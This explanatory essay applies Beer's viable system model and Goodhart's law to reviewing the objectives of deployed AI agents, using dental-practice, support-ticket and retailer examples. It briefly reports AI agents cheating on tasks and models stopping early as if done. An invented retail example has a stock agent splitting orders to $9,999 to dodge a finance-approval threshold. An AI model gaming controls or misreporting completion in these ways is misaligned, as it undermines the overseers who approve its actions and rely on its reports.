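# Using the viable system model to review the objectives of deployed AI agents

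## What does it mean to review an agent's objective rather than its performance?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to complete tasks with little step-by-step human direction. Organisations that run many agents usually check that each one works and meets its target, but they seldom ask whether the target still matters. In a review of an agent's objective, people with the power to act on their decision choose whether to keep, change or drop the objective.

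The viable system model is one possible framework for such reviews. The British management theorist Stafford Beer developed it over about thirty years, starting in the 1950s, to describe the functions that any organisation needs to keep a separate existence. One of these functions deals with the outside world and another with the organisation's purpose. Most of the evidence for the model concerns human organisations and comes from its supporters, so its value for software agents is uncertain.

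### Deployed agents and their objectives

Software development is the most mature use of agents. *Agentic AI* (Trent, 2026) describes a typical coding agent, which picks up a bug report or feature request, starts an isolated copy of the software, edits several files, runs the tests and submits the result for approval. Other agents work in groups. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, while bank staff remain responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate the engineering simulations behind grid planning, and engineers make the decisions. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

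An agent's objective is what its owners would say they deployed it to achieve. They can't install that objective directly, so they approximate it with instructions, a metric and a set of permissions, and they choose a model that already has tendencies from its training.

The instructions usually include a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any particular task. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes how the software founder Clement Pang uses system prompts in Intent, an open-source system for coordinating large numbers of agents. Each specialist agent has its own system prompt, and the agents share a written specification that they can search and edit as they work. The agents can therefore change the wording of the task themselves.

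The metric is the number owners use to judge whether the agent is meeting its objective. Permissions determine which data and tools the agent can access, and so how it can pursue the objective. Training leaves the agent with tendencies that no owner asked for. Pang found that models often stop early, as if the work were complete, and built Intent to prompt them when finishing one task allows another to start. Instructions, metric, permissions and training can conflict, and the owner may never have written down the objective behind them.

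### Three questions about one agent

Suppose a dental practice deploys an agent to text patients before their appointments. The objective is fewer missed appointments. The metric is the share of patients who confirm by text, and the practice manager wants 90 per cent.

To find out whether the agent did the task properly, someone has to read the messages and check that each went to the right patient, with the right date, at a reasonable hour.

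Reviewing an agent's performance means checking whether it hit its metric, and the result is a number, say 93 per cent. An agent that texts patients could write faultless messages and still fall short because patients ignore texts. It could also reach 93 per cent by pestering people until they reply, which is one of many ways a metric can mislead.

Reviewing an agent's objective means asking whether it is still worth pursuing. If demand in the town has grown and reception now fills any empty slot from a standby list within the hour, the practice loses almost nothing when a patient misses an appointment. The messages are still correct and the 93 per cent figure is still true, but the practice can't use either fact to decide whether to keep sending reminders.

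The practice might keep the objective anyway, because patients who miss check-ups end up with worse teeth. It might change the objective to filling empty slots quickly, or drop it and switch the agent off. Counting actual attendance instead of confirmations would be a smaller step, because it would improve the metric without changing the objective.

Good evidence about how well an agent performs its task can hide how little anyone knows about its objective. Trent attributes the success of coding agents to the fast, strict feedback they get from compilers and tests. Most business processes don't provide such clear feedback. But even code that passes every test can implement a feature that no customer wants.

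### How many agents organisations run

The owner of one reminder agent can answer all three questions quickly, but large organisations have too many agents for that. Landymore's *Oops* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on companies with this problem. Employees of DaVita, a kidney-care company, have created more than 10,000 agents. The 3,500 employees of FICO, known for its credit scores, create dozens of new agents every day. At Magnum Ice Cream, Michael Friedlander, the chief information officer for the Americas, expects many people to end up with the same types of agents.

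Landymore also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2026) that the average Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents by 2028, against fewer than 15 "today". Gartner published the forecast in April and gave the lower figure for 2025, which implies a ten-thousandfold rise in three years. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's report in November 2025 of more than 100,000 agents of its own, which alone would bring the mean across 500 firms to 200. Gartner must have meant a typical firm rather than the mean, or used a narrower definition of an agent.

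By March 2026 Microsoft's total had passed 500,000 agents, according to its *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. Some of that increase may reflect a better inventory, since the company refers to agents it now has "visibility into". The agents produce more than 65,000 responses a day, according to the same announcement. If both figures cover the same agents, each one responds about once every eight days on average. Even if every response came from a different agent, about 87 per cent of the agents would give no response on a given day, though a few may do background work that the figure doesn't include.

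The number of agents a company reports depends heavily on what it chooses to count. International Business Times UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 people at the consultancy McKinsey. LangChain's *Toyota Scales Enterprise AI with Deep Agents and LangSmith*, a vendor's account of a customer, reports just over 50 at Toyota North America, all in production. A large number of agents is also poor evidence that they help. In July, Gartner (2026) predicted that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40 per cent of salespeople would say the agents had made them more productive.

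Companies have begun to build tools for managing large numbers of agents. Microsoft uses its own product, Agent 365 (*Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion*, Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Its registry lists each agent's owner, source platform, where it appears, lifecycle stage and intended users. Administrators use it to find agents that are ownerless, unused or duplicated. Manual review is impractical at this scale, so they rely on automated rules to rank agents by permissions, data connections and usage. Gartner gives similar advice, including retiring redundant agents, and reports that only 13 per cent of organisations think they have the right governance in place.

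Such tools catch one easy kind of failed objective, the agent that nobody uses, but they would pass a busy agent with an owner and a pointless objective. The fields listed for the Microsoft registry do not include the objective, and Redmond Channel Partner notes that a surge in use may mean either business value or a new risk. Somebody has to review the purpose of the work, and that person may have reasons to avoid doing so. Sean Bruich, the technology chief of the drug company Amgen, told a meeting covered by Fortune (2026) that every AI pilot project comes with its own champion, team and performance indicators. He added that some firms are too slow to end the projects that produce no value.

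### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The difference between meeting a target and questioning it is much older than AI agents. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, the Harvard organisational scholar Chris Argyris (1991) explains it with a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68 degrees. He calls this single-loop learning. A thermostat that could ask "Why am I set at 68 ..." and then look for a setting that heated the room more economically would be doing double-loop learning.

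In this version, the imaginary thermostat questions its setting but still assumes that someone wants the room heated. For the dental practice, that would mean questioning the 90 per cent while still assuming that missed appointments matter. Reviewing the objective also requires asking whether anyone still uses the room. An earlier paper, *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982), comes closer to this. It describes a thermostat "questioning its order" and applies double-loop learning to cases in which an organisation must re-examine its underlying objectives and policies. Double-loop learning in this wider sense means changing the goal or rule as well as the actions that serve it.

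Argyris and Schon define single-loop learning as learning that changes a strategy, or the assumptions behind it, without changing the underlying values. In their example, quality inspectors report a defective product to production engineers, who may then change its specifications. The people at the factory have learned something without asking whether they should make the product.

Argyris thought that nearly all management systems served single-loop learning, including information systems, quality control and even the audits of quality control. At a large newspaper he advised, the top managers competed with each other so much that it harmed the business. Most of them wanted a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system. Argyris doubted that these would help but found them the technical advice. A year later, the managers who had pushed hardest for the new system admitted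 that some errors had gone but the more difficult ones had become harder to see within it. This is one adviser's account of one firm, but it gives some reason to doubt that a better dashboard for agents will lead anyone to question what the agents are for.

Argyris also spent fifteen years studying management consultants, and found them quick to improve other people's work but defensive about their own. In one meeting, a manager discussed his own mistakes on a project for about three hours, then invited his team to discuss theirs. The team members blamed the client and their managers, and the best suggestion one of them could offer was to "promise less" next time. This finding is about people who fear embarrassment, so it applies more readily to the owners of agents than to the agents, and the champion of an AI project is badly placed to judge whether the project should exist.

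### Beer's viable system model

Argyris described why organisations fail to question their goals, and Beer tried to work out which parts an organisation needs to adapt at all. Beer's field, management cybernetics, uses the study of control and communication in machines and living things to understand organisations. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, traces the idea to 1947 and 1948, when he ran an army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers and noticed patterns of behaviour that seemed to hold for both individuals and the group. He developed it in the steel industry during the 1950s. The Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan* describes his later career. He ran a consultancy of about 50 people, became development director of what was then the world's largest publishing company in 1966, and worked independently from 1970, including on a control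 system for the economy of Chile.

Beer used "viable" to mean "capable of independent existence". He saw complexity as the main threat to viability and measured it as variety, the number of distinct states a system can take. He took the law of requisite variety from the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. It holds that only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety of outcomes. If 12 different disturbances can affect a system and its regulator has 3 different responses, the regulator can reduce the possible outcomes to 4 at best. Beer's example of a response with too little variety is an order to cut all costs by 10 per cent. A rule that retires every agent after 90 days without use has the same weakness, because it treats a fraud detector that waits for rare events like an abandoned experiment.

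The model has five functions, with two special channels between them. Metaphorum's *Viable System Model*, a summary from a group that promotes Beer's work, describes the functions roughly as follows. The examples are again from the dental practice.

- System 1, operations, consists of the units that do the organisation's work, with as much freedom as the whole can allow them. In the practice these are the dentists, the front desk and the agents that handle reminders, bookings and bills.
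- System 2, coordination, resolves conflicts between those units. A rule that keeps the reminder agent and the billing agent from texting the same patient in the same hour belongs here.
- System 3, internal control, manages present operations, allocates resources and holds units to account. The practice manager does this when checking the monthly confirmation rate and setting the budget for messages.
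- The audit channel, System 3*, is occasional direct inspection of operations, bypassing their own reports. The manager uses it by opening twenty message threads at random and reading them.
- System 4, the intelligence function, studies the outside world and the future and proposes changes. Someone performs it by noticing that demand in the town has outgrown the practice and that a missed appointment no longer costs much.
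- System 5, the policy function, settles what the organisation is for and balances the present against the future. The partners perform it when they decide how far the practice exists to keep its chairs full and how far to keep its patients healthy.
- The alarm channel carries signals of serious trouble straight from operations to the policy function, and Beer called such signals algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. A receptionist uses it by phoning a partner at night because the agent has sent patients' records to strangers.
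- Recursion means that each unit contains the same structure as the whole, so that, in Beer's words, every viable system "contains and is contained in a viable system". The practice may belong to a chain of clinics, and its front desk, if it runs a dozen agents of its own, would need all five functions too.

Metaphorum says that in fifty years nobody has found a case in which the viable system model failed. Beer accepted that nobody can prove a model and that the test is whether evidence could show it to be false. The lack of failures ought to worry the model's supporters, because a framework that fits every organisation may be too loose to be tested this way.

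### Which functions ask which questions

Operations and the audit channel judge whether an agent did its task properly. Operations see the work as it happens, and the audit channel checks their account of it. Coordination deals with cases where each agent does its own task properly but the results conflict. Internal control checks whether the agent hit its metric. Microsoft's registry and automated rules fall almost wholly within internal control and audit.

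The intelligence and policy functions are jointly responsible for judging whether the objective is still worth pursuing. The intelligence function can discover that missed appointments no longer matter, but its report changes nothing unless someone has the authority to retire the agent. The policy function has that authority, but little reason to use it without the intelligence function. Internal control contributes information about what the agents can do and what a change would cost, and Beer's model depends on argument between it and the intelligence function. The alarm channel can force the question at short notice, but only when something has gone wrong badly enough for operations to notice, which won't happen if an agent is smoothly confirming appointments that nobody needs to protect.

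Who should review an objective depends on the level of recursion at which it is set. The front desk can decide that it no longer needs its reminder agent, but only the partners can decide that the practice should stop trying to keep every chair full. The board of an organisation with half a million agents could not review every objective, so people close to the work would have to do most of the reviews, and they may have built the agents themselves.

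## Why do agents' objectives stop being worth pursuing without anyone noticing?

An agent's objective can be worthless even while its metric keeps improving, and this can happen in four ways. Pressure to improve the metric can stop it from measuring what it was meant to measure. The world can change after the owners set the objective. Several agents can each meet their own objectives and still produce a bad overall result. The owners may also have chosen the wrong objective at the start. The best evidence concerns people whose work is judged by metrics, while much of what researchers know about groups of agents comes from simulations and invented cases.

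### A support agent that beats its target

In this invented example, a company deploys an agent to answer support tickets. The objective is to solve customers' problems at lower cost, and the metric is the share of tickets closed without a human. The company receives 100,000 tickets a month, and that share rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The agent now closes 20,000 tickets a month that staff used to handle, and the company saves $5.50 on each.

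Of the customers behind those 20,000 tickets, 1,000 leave who would otherwise have stayed. Each would have brought the company another $150 in profit.

| Item | Calculation | Monthly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Saved staff time | 20,000 × $5.50 | +$110,000 |
| Lost customers | 1,000 × $150 | −$150,000 |
| Net result | | −$40,000 |

The company breaks even at $110,000 ÷ $150, or about 733 departures, which is 3.7 per cent of its 20,000 customers, but in the example 5 per cent leave. The break-even point depends heavily on what each customer is worth. At $110 each, the company would break even with the example's 1,000 departures, and at $300 it would start losing money after about 367.

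This loss can go unnoticed even if nobody makes a mistake. The saving appears in the support budget the same month, but the departures appear later in another team's figures, with nothing linking them to the tickets. If the company has a million customers and normally loses 20,000 a month, losing another 1,000 raises departures by 5 per cent, which a price increase or a rival's discount could equally explain.

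### When the metric parts from the objective

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

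*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four different failures that the law covers. The support agent can illustrate all four.

- **Regressional.** A metric equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for noise. If the company tries fifty versions of the agent and keeps the one with the highest closure rate, part of that version's lead is luck, such as a month of easy tickets. No inexact metric avoids this.
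- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. At 60 per cent, the agent may be closing password resets and delivery queries. To reach 80 per cent it has to close billing disputes, where a closed ticket is much weaker evidence of a solved problem.
- **Causal.** Someone changes the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. If the company hides the button for reaching a person, more tickets close without a human and no more problems get solved.
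- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims responds to the metric. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A support manager with a bonus for closures has a similar incentive, and AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks too.

How much damage this does depends on how the error in the metric behaves. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the metric as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. They represent optimisation by looking only at cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. Suppose that *G* and *ξ* both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high threshold, the average value of the goal is then approximately

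*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 0.8, so raising the threshold by 10 units raises the goal by about 8. Among the highest-scoring cases, the metric gradually stops predicting which are best, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. When it doesn't, the goal can fall. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and raising the threshold by 10 units lowers the goal by 2.5. An agent that closes tickets mainly by wearing customers down would fit this case, because the error grows as the help shrinks.

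Errors with heavy tails, which occasionally take enormous values, are more dangerous because an extreme reading of the metric then almost always comes from an extreme error. Earlier work found a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which such an error is independent of a light-tailed goal and the goal stays below its maximum however far the metric rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example of the strong form, in which high errors go with low values of the goal and the goal falls towards its minimum. Owners can rarely apply these results directly, since they observe only the metric, not the goal or the error. The results do show that a metric can rise in the same way whether the objective is improving, stuck or getting worse.

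In 2026, some technology companies tracked their employees' use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Munis (2026) described a leaderboard, built by a Meta employee, that tracked token use by the company's more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". At Amazon, according to Fortune (2026), employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. By July both companies had scrapped the tracking, and Fortune quoted the Amazon executive Dave Treadwell asking staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The people gaming these metrics were employees who wanted status, so the case applies most directly to the people who own agents and are responsible for their metrics.

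A demanding target does not always lead to gaming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months. The metric was merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer per month. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

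He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. This separates the effect of the tools from anything that affected the whole company. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month of the mandate. In their preferred estimate, the researchers attribute a rise of about 1.46 times to AI use. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

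The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Routine maintenance did not explain the increase, as features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues treat these checks as evidence against gaming, and add that none of them measures what the new code accomplished. The company met its target with real work, but the study does not establish whether doing twice as much of it was worthwhile.

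### When the world changes

Missed appointments cost the dental practice little because it had a standby list, which was unrelated to the agent's work. At the software company, however, trying to reach the target changed what it measured.

In early 2025 a person had usually looked at a pull request before it was merged. The number of pull requests then rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. A merged pull request in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence that a colleague had read and understood the code, but counting merged requests did not reveal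 this change.

Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending may still have been worthwhile. Developers were no more likely to reverse merged changes, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a coarse measure and would miss code that becomes expensive to maintain over several years. A company that set the goal when pull requests were cheap and colleagues usually read them had good reason to review it.

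A change in technology can also move the bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

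The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product.

| Output | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. Software needs both code and human effort to review, combine and release it, and more code cannot make up for a shortage of that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where a value near zero means that neither can replace the other. In a simplified example with one stage of production and equal weight on code and human effort, this elasticity implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent if human effort stayed the same.

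Writing more code was a sensible objective for a team when writing was the slow step. Once agents write most of the code, the same team can far exceed its old target while releasing only slightly more software. This is an inference from the study, which examined output but not the targets developers worked under. Its main data come from public projects, so they provide little evidence about software that companies build for their own use.

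### When agents succeed separately and fail together

Objectives can also fail in combination. The Australian research group Gradient Institute studied this problem with support from the Australian government. Its report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), identifies six ways in which groups of agents within one organisation fail. Most involve agents making errors, misunderstanding each other or repeating each other's mistakes. One of the six, mixed-motive dynamics, is different because every agent may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

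Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer. One agent manages stock and is measured on how often products are available when customers order them. Another manages cash and is measured on how little money sits in unsold goods. The stock agent orders a three-month buffer, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. The cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some goods and has too much of others, and its profits collapse while both agents meet their metrics.

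The story is a little too neat, since in practice both metrics would probably show some strain. Empty shelves should lower the stock agent's score, and surplus goods should worsen the cash agent's. The story also doesn't show how often such conflicts happen. But it does show that neither agent's owner can decide alone how much cash the retailer will tie up to keep products available, so the retailer needs someone to settle that. A rule against splitting orders, which belongs to coordination (System 2 in Beer's model), would stop one tactic but leave that decision unmade.

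de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give a more exact account of how acceptable parts produce an unacceptable whole. The three work at the AI lab of the bank Santander. They consider two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin files, meaning short credit histories, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. Each component of the lending system estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It approves the loan if the result reaches a threshold.

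Suppose the penalty is 0.3 times the uncertainty, and the uncertainty is 0.30 for thick files and 0.65 for thin ones, which is close to where the paper's simulation starts. The component subtracts 0.09 from an applicant with a thick file and 0.195 from one with a thin file. If both start 0.15 above the threshold, the applicant with the thick file gets the loan and the other does not. The check on each component tests only whether applicants with the same final score receive the same decision. They always do, so every component passes on every decision even though the bank approves fewer people from the thin-file group.

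That argument proves by counterexample that local checks cannot guarantee a fair overall result. The simulation then ran 200 such components for 400 steps, with 20 repetitions. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no component violated a local check. A monitor that tracked the gap and reduced the components' authority when it grew held the gap at 5.2 points.

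These figures are not estimates for real banks. The components follow fixed formulas and contain no language models. The simulation makes them steadily more cautious in response to shared losses, so the widening gap is largely a result of the simulation's design. The monitor also has perfect information about the gap, and the simulation leaves out the cost of acting on that information. The paper does not establish that cautious lending is a bad objective. The bank can keep that objective and limit the gap between groups, but it has to state the limit for all the components together.

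Groups of real language models behave less predictably. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems, each made of three different models that discussed a case until they agreed. The systems judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a borrower would default. One measure of bias was the difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women.

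In one income system, the three models had bias gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 when they worked alone, and 0.133 or 0.136 together, depending on the discussion format. In another system, the group was less biased than any of its members. The median change in the gap was a reduction of about 3 per cent on the income task and 8 per cent on the credit task. But the distribution had a long tail, and on some measures bias grew as much as tenfold. The income test used 488 people, so chance may account for part of the smaller differences. Even so, a company that tests each model separately could easily miss the rare system that is far more biased than the models in it.

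Both finance studies give reason to expect that people in a working bank would miss the problem, because each owner looks at one component and the harm exists only in the total. Neither study tests whether people would in fact miss it.

### When the objective was wrong from the start

Whether the companies with token leaderboards chose the wrong metric or the wrong objective depends on what they wanted. If managers hoped that staff would discover useful applications of AI, the objective was reasonable but token counts were a poor measure of it, and a better metric would help. If they simply wanted staff to use more AI, token counts measured that quite well, trivial tasks included. The mistake was then the objective itself, which a better metric could not fix.

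People can keep working towards an objective long after they begin to doubt it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported a survey in which 58 per cent of respondents said that their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, while 57 per cent called this ineffective. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 15 per cent work for organisations that use a measure they consider ineffective. Accounting researchers have described a related habit, surrogation, in which managers forget what a measure represents and treat the measure as the objective. The survey suggests that organisations can also keep using a measure that some of their own staff consider ineffective.

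Cost made companies reconsider how they used AI. Uber spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months, according to Fortune. In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) described workplaces cutting back because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. By October, Amazon was telling its engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results, as Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reported. Amazon's instruction comes close to a change of objective, and it came after companies had been billed for the wasted tokens. The support agent's owners see the savings it produces but don't look where it causes losses, so no bill would prompt them to reconsider its objective.

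App developers may have made a similar mistake. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Developers had published more new apps since the middle of 2025, except on SourceForge, where the number changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. A developer who set out to publish more apps could have succeeded without being useful to anyone. The data can't distinguish bad apps from good ones that users have yet to find, so they don't prove that the objective was mistaken.

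An objective that was mistaken from the start is hard to detect because there is no earlier, better period to compare with. Suppose that, from its first day, the support agent had been driving away 5 per cent of the customers whose tickets it closed. At the 60 per cent target, it would have closed 60,000 tickets a month, saving $330,000 but losing 3,000 customers worth $450,000. The company would already have been losing $120,000 a month before anyone raised the target, and going back to 60 per cent would recover only $40,000 of the $160,000 it now loses each month.

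The owners could discover this by sending a random sample of tickets to staff and comparing how many customers leave in each group. If 2 per cent of customers leave in any month anyway, and 7 per cent leave after dealing with the agent, about 270 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The support team has little reason to order such a test while its own budget shows a saving.

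## How are the intelligence and policy functions supposed to change an organisation's purpose?

In Beer's model, an organisation changes its purpose through an argument between two groups. The people in internal control (System 3) argue from what the organisation does now, and the people in the intelligence function (System 4) argue from what is happening outside it and what may happen in the future. The policy function (System 5) settles any disagreement they can't resolve themselves. At the company with the support agent, nobody had the job of starting that argument, so nobody challenged the closure rate.

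Beer took much of this from Ashby, who worked out how far any regulator can control events and built a machine that could change its own rules. An organisation can't use either to decide which purposes are good. Beer thought the arrangement often fails because senior managers prefer the work they used to do.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents the law of requisite variety as a game between two players, D (disturbances) and R (the regulator). D picks a column of a table, then R sees D's choice and picks a row. The letter where the two meet is the outcome, and R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. The table here is Ashby's with its rows and columns swapped.

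| R's response | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 | D8 | D9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | k | m | b | c | h | j | a | l |
| β | f | e | k | b | q | h | d | p | n |
| γ | k | f | a | b | c | m | d | j | h |

No letter appears twice in the same row, so R can't get the same outcome twice from the same response. R can produce *k* against the first three disturbances by playing γ, α and β in turn. By then R has used all three responses and has to accept a new letter. Each outcome can therefore cover at most three disturbances, and nine disturbances lead to at least three outcomes. In general,

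*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) / *V*(responses),

where *V* is variety, the number of distinct possibilities. If *V* is a logarithm instead, the division becomes a subtraction.

The formula gives a lower limit, and a regulator may do worse. In Ashby's table, R can't get below five outcomes (*k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*) because of how the letters are arranged.

A regulator can also do better if its surroundings absorb some of the disturbance. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times in a row of the table, which divides the minimum number of outcomes by *k*. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, a *k* of 2 lowers that minimum from four to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is usually enough for it to find food and escape poison. A crude rule for retiring unused agents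 might work equally well in a company where anyone can restart an agent in a minute.

Ashby stressed that the law of requisite variety doesn't depend on experiment, since it is a theorem about how letters can fit into a table, so no case history could refute it. But it applies to an organisation only as far as someone can list the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and nobody can do that for a whole company. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls its use on human institutions "more art than science". Beer thought the law was as central to management as Newton's laws are to physics, and asked critics who found it obvious why managers constantly act as if it were false. That is a fair reply about managers, but it doesn't address the difficulty of counting a company's variety.

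### How variety changes between levels

Beer saw two remedies for a regulator that has too little variety. Managers can attenuate (reduce) the variety they face, amplify their own, or do both. *Cybernetics and organisational analysis* (Brocklesby, Cummings and Davies, 1991) illustrates this with a cat that lives near a dog. The cat can amplify its responses by getting better at climbing trees, or attenuate the threats by staying out of the dog's garden.

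Inside an organisation, most variety never needs to reach senior managers, because the units that meet it deal with it. Senior university officials can't follow research in every discipline, for example, so academics follow their own by reading journals and going to conferences. Beer wanted operational units to have autonomy because their managers can respond to local events that would overwhelm anyone further up.

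Information that does travel upwards is usually summarised, which permanently removes detail. Beer's example is a factory that calculates its costs as if its three shifts behaved identically. Nobody can work out what each shift produced from their total output. Beer accepted such losses as long as managers chose them deliberately and remembered them. The company with the support agent reduced 100,000 tickets a month to a single closure rate. Managers could not tell from that rate which customers had left, and they had never decided to ignore those customers.

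In the other direction, a short decision at the top has to produce many different actions. An order to cut all costs by 10 per cent can't do this. Beer contrasts it with a map reference, in which a few digits pick out one place among thousands. An instruction to drop any agent whose work no customer would miss is closer to a map reference, because it leads to different decisions in different places, provided someone in each knows the customers.

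A rough calculation shows how much a board has to leave to others. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each agent's objective either is or is not worth pursuing. If both were equally likely for every agent, describing them all would take 1,000 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per agent. Beer pointed out that the states of real systems are not equally likely. If one objective in a hundred has failed, and the failures are independent, an efficient description needs only about 81 bits on average. But a quarterly report with ten yes-or-no lines carries at most 10 bits, so the board can't use it to work out which agents to stop.

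Ashby reached a similar conclusion about dictators. A regulator can't control more than it can take in and pass on, so by this measure Hitler's control over Germany was "just 1 man-power".

More information doesn't help if an organisation still has few ways to respond. Beer observed that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so most of the names made no difference to the patient's treatment. A company could likewise diagnose every agent in detail and still have no response except switching it off.

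### The argument between present and future

A chart in the appendix to Beer's *Diagnosing the System* labels System 3 "inside and now", System 4 "outside and future" and System 5 "policy". These are kinds of work that need not match departments, so a partner in a small dental practice might do all three in one afternoon.

Brocklesby and colleagues describe how Systems 3, 4 and 5 would interact at a car maker. The marketing department, which does System 4's work, wants to sell six models because its research suggests that fewer won't satisfy the market. The production managers, in System 3, want to keep the existing four because adding more would mean reorganising the factory and raising costs. The company's strategy promises a wide range of quality family cars at a reasonable price. Marketing can cite the promise of a wide range and production can cite the promise of a reasonable price,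 so System 5 has to decide how to interpret the strategy.

The example explains the disagreement well, but the company's purpose hardly changes in it. Whether it makes four models or six, it still sells family cars. For the purpose to change, the marketing department would have to find, say, that families had begun to hire cars when they needed them. The board would then have to treat its strategy as open to change and decide whether to remain a manufacturer.

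For the support agent, the same loop might run as follows.

1. The support managers, in internal control, report that the agent closes 80 per cent of tickets and saves $110,000 a month compared with the old rate.
2. The intelligence staff notice that more customers are leaving and suspect the agent.
3. The support managers object that the company has just raised its prices. They also explain what it would cost to give the tickets back to people.
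4. The intelligence staff look at the 20,000 tickets a month that the agent closes only because its rate has risen, and send a random sample of them to human staff. They find that the agent drives away 5 per cent of the customers behind those tickets, or 1,000 a month, at a cost of $150,000.
5. Both sides can now compare the two sums. They agree that people should handle billing disputes again, and nobody above them needs to get involved.
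6. They can't agree about a group of elderly customers who find the agent hard to use and bring in almost no profit. The directors, in the policy function, have to decide whether the company exists partly to serve them.
7. The directors decide that it does. The owners rewrite the agent's objective, and then its instructions, metric and permissions.

In steps 3 and 4 the intelligence staff and the support managers correct each other. The intelligence staff might have blamed the agent for the effect of a price rise if the support managers had not been involved, and the support managers would have had no reason to look at departures without the intelligence staff. Nobody decides what the company is for until step 6, when the directors can do so because the others have already dealt with the questions of fact and cost.

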